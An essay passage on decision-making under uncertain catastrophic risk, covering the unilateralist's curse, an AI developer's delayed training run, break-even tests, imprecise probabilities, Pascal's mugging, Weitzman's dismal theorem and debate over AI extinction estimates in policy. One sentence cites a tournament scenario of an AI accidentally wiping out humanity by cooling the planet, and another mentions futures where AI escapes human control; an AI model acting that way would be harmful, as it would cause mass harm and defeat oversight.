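Independent judgments make an average of many opinions more accurate, but here they increase the risk. If all ten laboratories relied on the same report, they would be right or wrong together, and the probability of a release would be only 10%. The curse also applies when any member of a group can block something. If ten countries must all agree to a worthwhile treaty, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it, the treaty has a 65% chance of failing.

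Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, and describe several ways to do it. The simplest is to share evidence and discuss it. But the parties may not know who the others are, they may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes sharing the information could itself cause harm.

Without communicating with the others, a laboratory can ask what it should believe if its own estimate were the most favourable of the ten. Careful bidders make the same allowance at auctions. In the simplest version of the model, the true values of projects and the errors in judging them follow bell curves of the same width. If two actors could go ahead, each should do so only if the project looks at least 0.54 standard deviations better than doing nothing. With four actors, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation. Making this allowance requires a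 rough idea of how many others could act, and few people can do the calculation for a real decision. A forum post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, stresses that the curse affects people who take their own estimates at face value, not everyone who can act alone.

The remaining approach is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide. If the ten laboratories voted and went ahead only with a majority, the probability of a mistaken release would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000, provided their errors were independent and all ten obeyed the result. American microbiologists did something similar by consensus in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the next year. Where a law already covers the decision, people can simply follow it, but national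 laws leave the same problem between nations, since the most permissive country decides whether the release goes ahead. It is also unclear who should vote. A poll of those able to release an organism leaves out the other people it might harm, including those who chose not to develop the ability because they thought it too dangerous.

A rule against acting alone would also have stopped some people who were right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They suggest that we may remember such people's successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too strongly for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends the opposite view.

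The disagreement partly depends on what happens after someone acts. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society lacks such safeguards, as it often does with rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. That seems right, since an irreversible mistaken release is much worse than a failed drug trial.

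### A delayed training run

AI developers are in a similar position, because one company's caution does not bind the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers can change the size of the risk by how they train, test and secure their systems. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. In the same essay, published on 30 November 2026, he announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

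The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects that include alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

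In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. The group thinks this estimate is slightly low. It expects more from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. If Anthropic did this throughout the period of fastest progress, the waits would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

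These estimates measure time gained, not risk avoided. Six weeks of successful security work could reduce the danger even if powerful systems arrived no later than they would have otherwise, while a longer delay might achieve nothing if the company wasted it. Measuring the effect on risk would require conditional forecasts of the chance of catastrophe with and without the delay. It is also uncertain how much the delay changed the company's plans. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

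The risk also depends on how other developers respond. If one of the ten laboratories gave up its ability to release the organism and the other nine carried on, the probability of a release would fall only from 65% to 61%. Amodei argues that careful companies set an example. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. Lifland doubts that setting an example and domestic regulation would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

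## Choosing when the probability is uncertain

A company deciding whether to delay a training run, or a government deciding whether to pay for a safeguard, has to choose before anyone knows how large the danger is. For a single choice judged by expected value, only the expected probability matters, and how uncertain that probability is makes no difference. A very uncertain probability can therefore guide such a choice, though critics often say it can't. The uncertainty does matter when people can learn more before choosing or will face the same danger many times, and some philosophers and economists think it should matter in other cases too.

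### One choice, three kinds of doubt

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a precaution would certainly prevent it at a loss of 2. Anna knows that the chance of catastrophe is 5.05%. Ben gives equal credence to 10% and 0.1%. Carla thinks the disaster is either certain or impossible, as with the strangelets, and has 5.05% credence that it is certain. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 100 times the expected chance, or 5.05 for all three. They should therefore all take the precaution, but not if it meant losing 6.

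This also holds for people who are averse to risk. Someone who especially dreads large losses may count the catastrophe as 300 instead of 100, but she will count it as 300 whatever its chance turns out to be, so the expected chance is still all she needs to know about its probability. That a risk "could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%" is therefore no reason to ignore it.

### The break-even test

Many decisions don't require an exact credence. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without the precaution, L the loss, C the cost of the precaution, and r the fraction of the risk that it removes. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L, and taking the precaution has an expected cost of C + p × (1 − r) × L. The precaution is worth taking if

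p > C / (L × r).

An imaginary programme costs $2 billion and would remove a quarter of the risk of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The break-even probability is 2 / (5,000 × 0.25), or 0.16%. One expert puts the risk at 2% and another at 0.2%. Their estimates differ tenfold, but both should support the programme, since the first expects it to prevent $25 billion of losses and the second $2.5 billion. If it cost $10 billion, the break-even probability would be 0.8%, and only the first should support it. At $50 billion it would be 4%, and both should oppose it.

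In the same way, the AI specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI lead to different decisions only about precautions whose break-even probability lies between those figures. For any other precaution, we don't need to decide which group to believe. But a probability above break-even shows only that a precaution is better than nothing. Another use of the money might do more good, and the two experts may still disagree about how much more precaution to take.

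The effectiveness of a precaution is often as uncertain as the risk. If the programme might remove from 2.5% to 25% of the danger, the break-even probability for the $2 billion version ranges from 1.6% down to 0.16%, so arguing about r can be as useful as arguing about p.

Averaging p and r separately is also a mistake if they are connected. Suppose Ben's precaution removes all of the risk if the chance is 0.1%, but only a tenth of it if the chance is 10%, because the worse danger is harder to control. Multiplying the averages gives an expected benefit of 5.05 × 0.55, or about 2.8, which seems to justify a cost of 2. But the benefit is 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the correct expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, which is less than the cost.

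### Finding out first

Now suppose that Ben, whose precaution is fully effective again, can find out which chance is the real one before he decides. If it is 10%, he will pay 2 for the precaution. If it is 0.1%, he will do without it and accept an expected loss of 0.1. His expected cost falls from 2 to

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05.

Ben should therefore pay up to 0.95 for the answer. Anna, who already knows the chance, should pay nothing, although her expected chance is the same as his. Information is valuable only if it might change the decision. If Ben had been unsure whether the chance was 10% or 4%, the answer would have been worthless to him too, because both are above the break-even probability of 2%.

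Real studies make mistakes. If a study gives the right answer 90% of the time whichever chance is correct, Ben's expected cost is about 1.55 and the study is worth about 0.45. If it is right only 70% of the time, it is worth nothing, because even after a reassuring result his expected chance would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 3.07%, and he would still take the precaution. The study has to be right about 81% of the time before its result can change his decision.

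Waiting is also risky, because the catastrophe may happen in the meantime. Ben should wait for a free and perfect study only if less than about a fifth of the total risk falls in the waiting period. If he can cancel the precaution later and recover most of its cost, he can take it now and study the danger afterwards.

Waiting to see whether disaster strikes is a very poor way to study the risk. If Ben's figures are chances per century, it would take 14 centuries without a catastrophe to bring his expected chance below 2%.

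### Facing the same danger every year

The doubt around a chance also matters when people face the danger repeatedly. Suppose the annual risk of a catastrophe is either 1% or 0.01%, with equal credence in each, and that it stays the same every year. The probability of surviving 1,000 years is

0.5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.5 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 45%.

Nearly all of this comes from the second term. Applying the average risk of 0.505% every year would instead give 0.99495¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

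The average is right for the first year. After that it is too high, because each year of survival is evidence for the lower risk. After 100 years of survival, credence in the 1% figure should have fallen from 50% to 27%, and the expected risk for the next year from 0.505% to 0.28%. After 500 years, the expected risk should be about 0.017%. A person who keeps using 0.505% is treating the annual risk as known, and so ignores the evidence from the years she has survived.

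This uncertainty affects the common practice of extending a one-year forecast over many years. Suppose an expert gives nuclear war a 1% chance next year. If she is sure that the annual risk is 1%, the chance of war within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%. If her 1% is an even split between an annual risk of 2% and no risk at all, the chance is 43%. Both figures assume that the annual risk stays constant, which is doubtful for a fast-changing technology such as AI.

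The spread can also change the value of a lasting precaution. In the 1,000-year example, the expected time until catastrophe is 100 years at the higher risk and 10,000 at the lower, which averages 5,050 years. At a constant 0.505%, the average of the two risks, it would be only 198 years. A reform that permanently halved the annual risk would double the expected time, so it would add about 5,050 years. Calculating from the average risk would wrongly put the gain at only 198 years.

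### Should a credence be a single number?

In the examples so far, everyone could say how much credence to give each probability. Researchers use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where the evidence is too poor to do this. Ben might not know whether to give the 10% figure a tenth of his credence, half or nine tenths.

The philosopher James M. Joyce thinks that someone with unspecific evidence should refuse to pick a number. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) quotes him calling imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Elga illustrates the appeal of this view with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems silly to say you should be 54% confident that the next object will be toothpaste, and a faster computer wouldn't help, because the evidence doesn't support any exact figure.

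Joyce represents a person's state of mind as a set of probability functions, which philosophers often picture as a committee whose members each have precise opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that every member updates separately on new evidence. Ben's committee would contain members with every credence in catastrophe from 0.1% to 10%.

Elga objects that nobody has a good account of how such a person should act. He imagines two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, offered one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. Nobody with a single credence in rain would refuse both, because A is attractive to anyone whose credence is below 60% and B to anyone whose credence is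 above 40%. But if a person's credence is the range from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at some credences in the range and bad at others. If she may therefore refuse either bet, she may refuse both.

The same permission would let a government waste money on safety. With a range of 0.1% to 10%, it could refuse the precaution at a price of 1 because the optimists on its committee think it is worth only 0.1. The next day, having learned nothing new, it could buy the same precaution for 8 because the pessimists think it is worth 10. It would then have paid 7 more than it needed to.

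Elga considers several repairs. The person could always bet according to the midpoint of her range, but she would then act exactly like someone with a credence of 45%, and it would be unclear what the range was for. She could narrow her range after each choice, but then putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain. Or she could treat refusing both bets as irrational, even though either refusal is acceptable by itself. Elga objects that someone who cares only about money has the same reasons for and against Bet B whether or not she was offered Bet A.

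Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that these assumptions about rational choice are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Common sense partly supports this, since people do plan ahead and keep track of what they have already turned down. Still, Elga's argument gives an institution that makes many related decisions a good practical reason to use the same number in all of them. The argument doesn't require everyone to use that number, since Elga allows that two people with the same evidence might reasonably have different precise credences.

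### Rules for choosing with a range

Someone who does use a range of probabilities needs a rule for choosing. Elga criticizes a rule called Liberal, which allows any option that is best according to at least one probability in the range. Liberal allows Ben to either take or refuse a precaution costing 2, so it doesn't help him decide.

Other rules build in ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Daniel Ellsberg made the idea famous in 1961. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 balls in an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. One formal version, called MaxMinEU, ranks each option by its lowest expected value across the range of probabilities. Without the precaution, Ben's worst expected loss is 10, so under this rule he should pay up to 10 for it.

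This rule can handle Elga's bets if the person looks ahead. Suppose she has taken Bet A. Its worst expected result, at an 80% probability of rain, is a loss of $5. Adding Bet B guarantees her a gain of $5, so she will take B. If she had refused A, she would refuse B as well and end up with nothing. She foresees this, so she takes both. Elga originally said that a rule of this kind often permits refusing both, but *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* lists that passage among his mistakes.

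The rule's drawback is that the committee's most pessimistic member decides everything. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object in *Tough enough?* that it ignores all the moderate opinions. The rule also doesn't always favour precautions. If Ben couldn't rule out a 9% chance that the precaution would itself cause the catastrophe, the precaution's worst case would be a loss of 11, and the rule would require him to reject it, however far-fetched that possibility was.

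Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust decision-making, an approach that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term policy. Analysts run a computer model many times with different assumptions to see where each policy does badly, rather than looking for the best option on one forecast. In one such study, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions. The combination did best when the probabilities of severe climate damage and of certain departures from standard economics were both moderate or high.

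A method like this can help people find better options as well as compare the ones they have. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of a city planning flood walls, where a preliminary analysis may lead the planners to a layout they hadn't considered. Ben might find a cheap temporary safeguard to use while he learns more.

The method is often paired with robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that is good enough across the widest range of possibilities. An older rule, the domain criterion, instead favors the option that is *best* across the widest range. The table applies both rules to Ben's range of 0.1% to 10%, for precautions that cost 2 and 6. Each percentage point of the range counts equally, and an option is "good enough" if its expected loss, including the cost of the precaution, is below a fixed limit.

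| Rule | Precaution costs 2 | Precaution costs 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, using 5.05% | Take it | Refuse it |
| Liberal | Either | Either |
| MaxMinEU (ambiguity aversion) | Take it | Take it |
| Domain criterion | Take it (best on 81% of the range) | Refuse it (best on 60%) |
| Robust satisficing, limit of 7 | Take it | Take it |
| Robust satisficing, limit of 5 | Take it | Refuse it |

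All the rules except Liberal agree about the cheaper precaution. They disagree about the more expensive one, and robust satisficing gives either answer depending on the limit. A precaution costing 6 is good enough at every probability if the limit is 7 and at none if it is 5. Ben can use this rule without arguing about probabilities, but he needs to decide what loss he can accept.

Another problem with the domain criterion is that "the largest share of the range" depends on the scale used to measure it. On a logarithmic scale, where the step from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the step from 1% to 10%, the cheaper precaution is best on only 35% of the range, so under the criterion Ben should refuse it. Choosing a scale is much like choosing credences. Mogensen and Thorstad, following the statistician Leonard Savage, raise the general worry that if the probabilities in the range are candidates for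 the right one, and we weight them, we can average them and end up with a single probability again. A follower of Joyce can answer that none of them is the right one, because the right response to the evidence is the whole range. But Mogensen and Thorstad note that advocates of robust decision-making often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a right one exists.

Mogensen and Thorstad's main argument for settling for "good enough" comes from voting theory. If 60% of a committee prefers a mixed climate policy and 40% a carbon tax, splitting the mixed policy into two similar versions may divide its supporters 30–30, and the tax wins. Under approval voting, where members vote for every option they find acceptable, most supporters of one version would approve of the other too, so the split does no harm. This matters because policies can be split almost endlessly. For the same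 reason, Mogensen and Thorstad want a fixed limit instead of the usual measure, regret, which compares each option with the best one available and so changes with the list of options. They add that a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if we found out that nothing could have prevented it. They don't claim to have settled the matter, since another voting method might be better still.

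I would start with expected value and use the other rules as a check. If they all favour the same option, as they mostly do for the cheaper precaution, there is no need to choose between the rules. If they disagree, the decision is close enough that the weight given to the worst case matters, and the people deciding should state that weight openly.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The break-even test is awkward because the probability needed to justify a precaution shrinks towards zero as the loss grows. Suppose extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, and a project costs as much as saving a thousand people today. The project passes the test if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than one in ten trillion. For most projects, no one could be sure that the reduction is smaller than that. In Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger exploits the same problem by promising an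 enormous reward in exchange for the victim's wallet. However little the victim believes him, a large enough promise makes handing it over the better bet.

It is hard to avoid this conclusion without accepting something else that seems wrong. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

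Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has at least one of three implications. Under a reckless theory, it is reasonable to choose the final ticket. Under a timid theory, there is a point at which no increase in the reward, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. Under the third kind of theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

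A theory can be timid by putting a ceiling on value. If no loss counts for more than a billion deaths, a 10⁻²⁰ chance of any loss, however large, is worth almost nothing to prevent. But Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness especially hard to believe, since further years of suffering don't seem to matter less when many have come before. They also show that timid theories can make the right choice depend on remote events we can't affect. If total value has a ceiling, for instance, the importance of saving people here could depend on how many happy lives there have been in distant galaxies.

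Another way to be timid is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends this against the devil's argument by applying the threshold to the small drops in probability as well as to the final ticket. But a simple threshold can fail when small risks add up. If a government ignored every risk below one in a million, it could approve 10,000 independent activities that each had a one in two million chance of causing a catastrophe, and so accept a total risk of about 0.5%. To avoid this, it would need to apply the threshold to the combined risk of its policies.

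*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) treats the paradox as less serious. It argues that decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that we can reasonably put it aside in those cases, since people have managed without it for most of history. That seems sensible for the devil's ticket, but it is less helpful for deciding how large a value has to be before we put the theory aside.

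Many existential risk estimates are far above such tiny probabilities. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure or guard against one-in-a-million risks. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work on AI safety, when asked for the probability of extinction within a decade, gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and never anything like one in a sextillion. If they are right, one can care about the danger without appealing to the vast number of people who might live in the future.

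But a high probability of catastrophe doesn't fully answer the objection. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* argues that what matters is the probability that one's own action makes a difference, which in the break-even test is p × r. If a donation would remove only a trillionth of a 10% risk, the donor has one chance in ten trillion of preventing the catastrophe. The same post argues that a person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe isn't so small. A government or a large company can usually expect to remove a much bigger share of a risk than a single donor, so the objection is weaker against public safeguards than against some private gifts.

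### Weitzman's dismal theorem

So far the loss has been fixed at 100, but the damage from climate change could be mild or ruinous. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argues that even without muggers or devils, extreme possibilities can dominate a decision because we don't know how bad things could get.

He argues that if we knew how widely outcomes were spread, we might use a bell curve, on which extreme events are extremely improbable. But we have to estimate the spread from limited data. Averaging over its possible values gives a curve with fatter tails, on which the probability falls much more slowly as outcomes become more extreme. He also notes that an extra dollar is more valuable the poorer people are. On a standard assumption, cutting consumption to a tenth makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable.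 The result depends on whether the probability falls faster than this value rises. The table multiplies the probability by the value for a tail in which each further tenfold fall in consumption is ten times less likely, and for one in which it is a thousand times less likely.

| Consumption left | Value of an extra dollar | Probability, fat tail | Product | Probability, thinner tail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
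| 10% | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

The products quickly become negligible with the thinner tail but keep growing with the fat tail, which makes the expected value of an extra dollar in the future infinite. This result, called the dismal theorem, apparently implies that society should give up almost everything today to provide for the future.

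The obvious reply is to cut off the table, as Weitzman does by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum. He ties the minimum to how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. With the value usually given to one person's life, about 100 times annual consumption, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption. If civilization is worth ten times more per person, the minimum is 0.1%. He argues that the answer then depends on the cut-off. In the fat-tailed column, the total is 11 with a cut-off of 1% and 111 with a cut-off of 0.1%. In the thinner-tailed column, the totals are 1.1 and 1.11.

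This is consistent with the rule that only expected chances matter in a single choice. Uncertainty about the scale of the damage changes the decision by raising the expected chance of the worst outcomes. Weitzman notes that ordinary expected-utility theory can therefore explain why people might fear unknown risks more than known ones, without a separate rule of ambiguity aversion.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, answers that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that zero consumption is infinitely bad. If it were, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of its hitting the Earth were 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, and no society behaves like that. Another is that the tail is fat enough. Nordhaus found that large falls in output were quite common in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, but that the tail was too thin to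 produce an infinite result unless people were much more risk-averse than they normally seem to be. However, wars and depressions in single countries may be a poor guide to a disaster that strikes every country at once.

Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagree about how much the planet could warm. Weitzman averaged the upper ends of 22 studies, added the effect of gases escaping from thawing soils, and estimated that a doubling of greenhouse gases would have about a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C and about a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain". Nordhaus objects that averaging the upper ends gives imprecise studies too much influence, and argues from 400,000 years of ice-core data that warming above about 12°C can be ruled out. If he is right, the tail of the distribution stops before it can make the expected loss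 infinite. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-tailed uncertainty in the economics of catastrophic climate change*, maintains that his main conclusions would hold even if the mathematics were changed.

Nordhaus's most useful objection is that the theorem leaves out policy. If the worst asteroids can't be stopped, their probability doesn't affect how much to spend on stopping asteroids, however terrible they would be. He suggests checking whether a decision stops changing as the analysis includes rarer and rarer events. A city might forbid building within 100 metres of a fault to guard against earthquakes that come once a century. It can repeat the analysis for earthquakes that come once in 1,000 years, then once in 10,000. If the answer stays near 100 metres, the city can stop worrying about even rarer earthquakes. If it goes from 200 metres to 400 and then to 1,000, the decision depends on events that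 nobody has good evidence about.

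## Whether such estimates should guide public policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that officials should not act on estimates of extinction risk from AI because nobody can justify the numbers well enough. A city that forbids building near a fault can show residents the record of past earthquakes, but a government that restricted AI because of a 3% chance of extinction would have to explain where the 3% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to researchers making these forecasts or to companies using them. Their argument is partly about how well anyone can estimate the risk and partly about what a government owes the people whose freedom it limits.

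### Three ways to back up a probability

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of her estimate by pointing to similar past cases, deriving the probability from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust her judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction from AI.

Past cases are most useful when they closely resemble the new one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers it uses for comparison, and insurers can tolerate that. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that we can't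 learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Some estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as many computations as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than asteroid physics, and it is irrelevant to whether people would lose control of such a system.

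The remaining basis for these estimates is judgment. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. In their written reasons, participants speculated rather than using quantitative models. One scenario, for example, had an AI accidentally wiping out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Policymakers can't use track records to decide whose judgment to trust, because no forecaster has one on anything close to this question.

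All this is a good reason to doubt any particular number, but it doesn't make the risk low. Suppose an official who was sure the risk was 1% learns the estimate is unreliable, and gives equal credence to 0.01%, 1% and 10%. Her average estimate of the risk rises to about 3.7%.

### Policies that help at any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with many estimates of the risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible, an approach they call resilience. Their examples, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, include helping hospitals, schools and power grids find weaknesses in their computer systems, and screening orders for synthetic biology more carefully. These measures would also protect against human attackers who don't use AI.

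A policy whose benefits justify it even if the AI risk is zero passes the break-even test at every probability, so officials can adopt it without settling on an estimate of the risk. People with opposite views of AI can also agree on it. For example, the reply *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a tool much like earlier technologies, but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct.

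But not every resilience measure passes. Narayanan and Kapoor set out their general view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). According to a summary of that essay, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), some of their proposals help whatever happens with AI, while others assume it stays under human control. The measures that assume human control might fail in exactly the future that worries Hubinger.

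The larger difficulty is with policies that would not be worthwhile if the risk were zero. Suppose a restriction would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 1%. An official who sets aside all the estimates must still decide whether to adopt it, and declining is right only if the risk is below 1%. If she accepts only policies that would be worthwhile at zero risk, she will make the same choices as someone who is certain that the risk is zero.

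A reader made a similar objection in the essay's comments, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk if the forecasts are so unreliable. The reader also asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. We can partly answer the first question, because we can sometimes know whether a measure increases or reduces a danger without knowing how likely the danger is. For example, locking a fire exit makes a building more dangerous whatever the chance of a fire.

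Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that rivals can match the most advanced AI systems within months, so a government trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation would need tighter and tighter controls. A single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat those controls and leave society unprepared. They also recall that the United States once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

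These arguments concern the effectiveness and drawbacks of restrictions, and people can examine them without agreeing on the probability of extinction. The arguments are stronger against permanent bans than against short delays. The pair accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and do not try to quantify probabilities. They warn that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. An official also needs to know how much harm those measures would prevent if AI doesn't turn out to be normal, and how likely that is. Planning for the median outcome leaves out less likely futures, which may contain most of the expected harm.

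### The burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restricting people requires more justification than leaving them alone, and that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs "that reasonable people can reject". Someone who benefits from open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, may fairly ask why she should give them up when experts' estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of ten. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why forecasters might exaggerate the danger but say little about why forecasters might underestimate it. In a footnote, they explain that the burden of evidence is asymmetric because people use high estimates to argue for restrictions.

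This step is a claim about politics and isn't evidence about the probability. Criminal courts follow a similar rule. Jurors who think a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should acquit him, because the state must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, but the acquittal doesn't make him any less likely to have committed the crime. Likewise, a government could believe that AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction and still conclude that it can't justify a particular restriction to the public. The government would be wrong to then treat the risk as lower than 3%. And because Narayanan and Kapoor examine only the biases that push estimates up, we can't tell from their list whether the estimates are too high overall.

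People can also dispute the political principle. For new medicines, governments put the burden of proof on the company rather than the regulator, so the company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Which rule suits AI depends on whether building a powerful system is more like publishing a book or exposing other people to a danger they haven't agreed to. The people exposed can also ask for a justification, and they can reasonably reject an estimate of 0.01% just as others reject one of 3%.

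In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan replace the simple contrast between restriction and freedom with a scale. A government intervention is more "extraordinary" if it responds to harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, if it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order. The more of these features it has, the better its justification must be. An emergency ban on releasing models because criminals might misuse them has all three features, while a law that makes companies pay for damage their own systems have done has none.

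This scale seems more useful than a general rule against acting on probabilities, because it lets officials demand stronger evidence for more extraordinary measures, though the pair don't specify how much stronger. Their second feature also fits misuse better than accidents, because a company that loses control of its own system is responsible.

### What numbers add to a debate

People reason with estimates of risk even when they don't state them. Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, told Rodriguez and Harris that when legislators hold hearings on AI, they already assume that the risk is above zero and big enough to matter. They seldom say how big they think it is. Published estimates give people something to discuss and disagree with. Someone can say, for example, that she is far less worried than the experts in the tournament, or that they overlooked something important.

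Karger compares this with the surveys in which economists have forecast inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. Repeating the same questions for decades shows how beliefs change. But economists soon learn what inflation was and can grade the forecasts. A long series of extinction forecasts could show that experts had become more worried, but not whether they were right to be. Only some related forecasts can be graded, such as those about AI's progress in mathematics.

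Karger acknowledges that forecasters don't yet know how best to elicit very small probabilities, and that there is little evidence so far that policymakers benefit from the judgments of people recruited online. He thinks officials will find it hard to rely on a "black box number" and easier to rely on an analyst who explains how the danger might arise. Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to publish their methods and evidence, and praise the tournament for doing so. Both sides agree that estimates should come with reasons, but they disagree about whether officials should use an estimate when the reasons are weak.

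### Reporting confidence with the probability

One way to handle weak reasons for an estimate is to state how good they are. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a paper by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who argue that two forecasts with the same probability can call for different decisions. Friedman and Zeckhauser separate three aspects of confidence: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how much the estimate is likely to change as new information arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the evidence behind AI extinction forecasts is unreliable and that reasonable opinions about the risk vary widely.

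The asteroid 2024 YR4 and the tournament's AI experts provide a good comparison, since both produced an estimate of about 3%.

| | Asteroid impact, 18 February 2025 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 3.1% | 3% (experts' median) |
| Evidence | Telescope measurements and a well-tested theory of gravity | Judgment, with no tested theory |
| Range of opinion | 2.8% to 3.1% (two space agencies) | 0.25% to 12% (middle half of the experts) |
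| Effect of new information | Fell to 0.28% after two more nights of data | Best question due by 2030 would barely narrow the disagreement |

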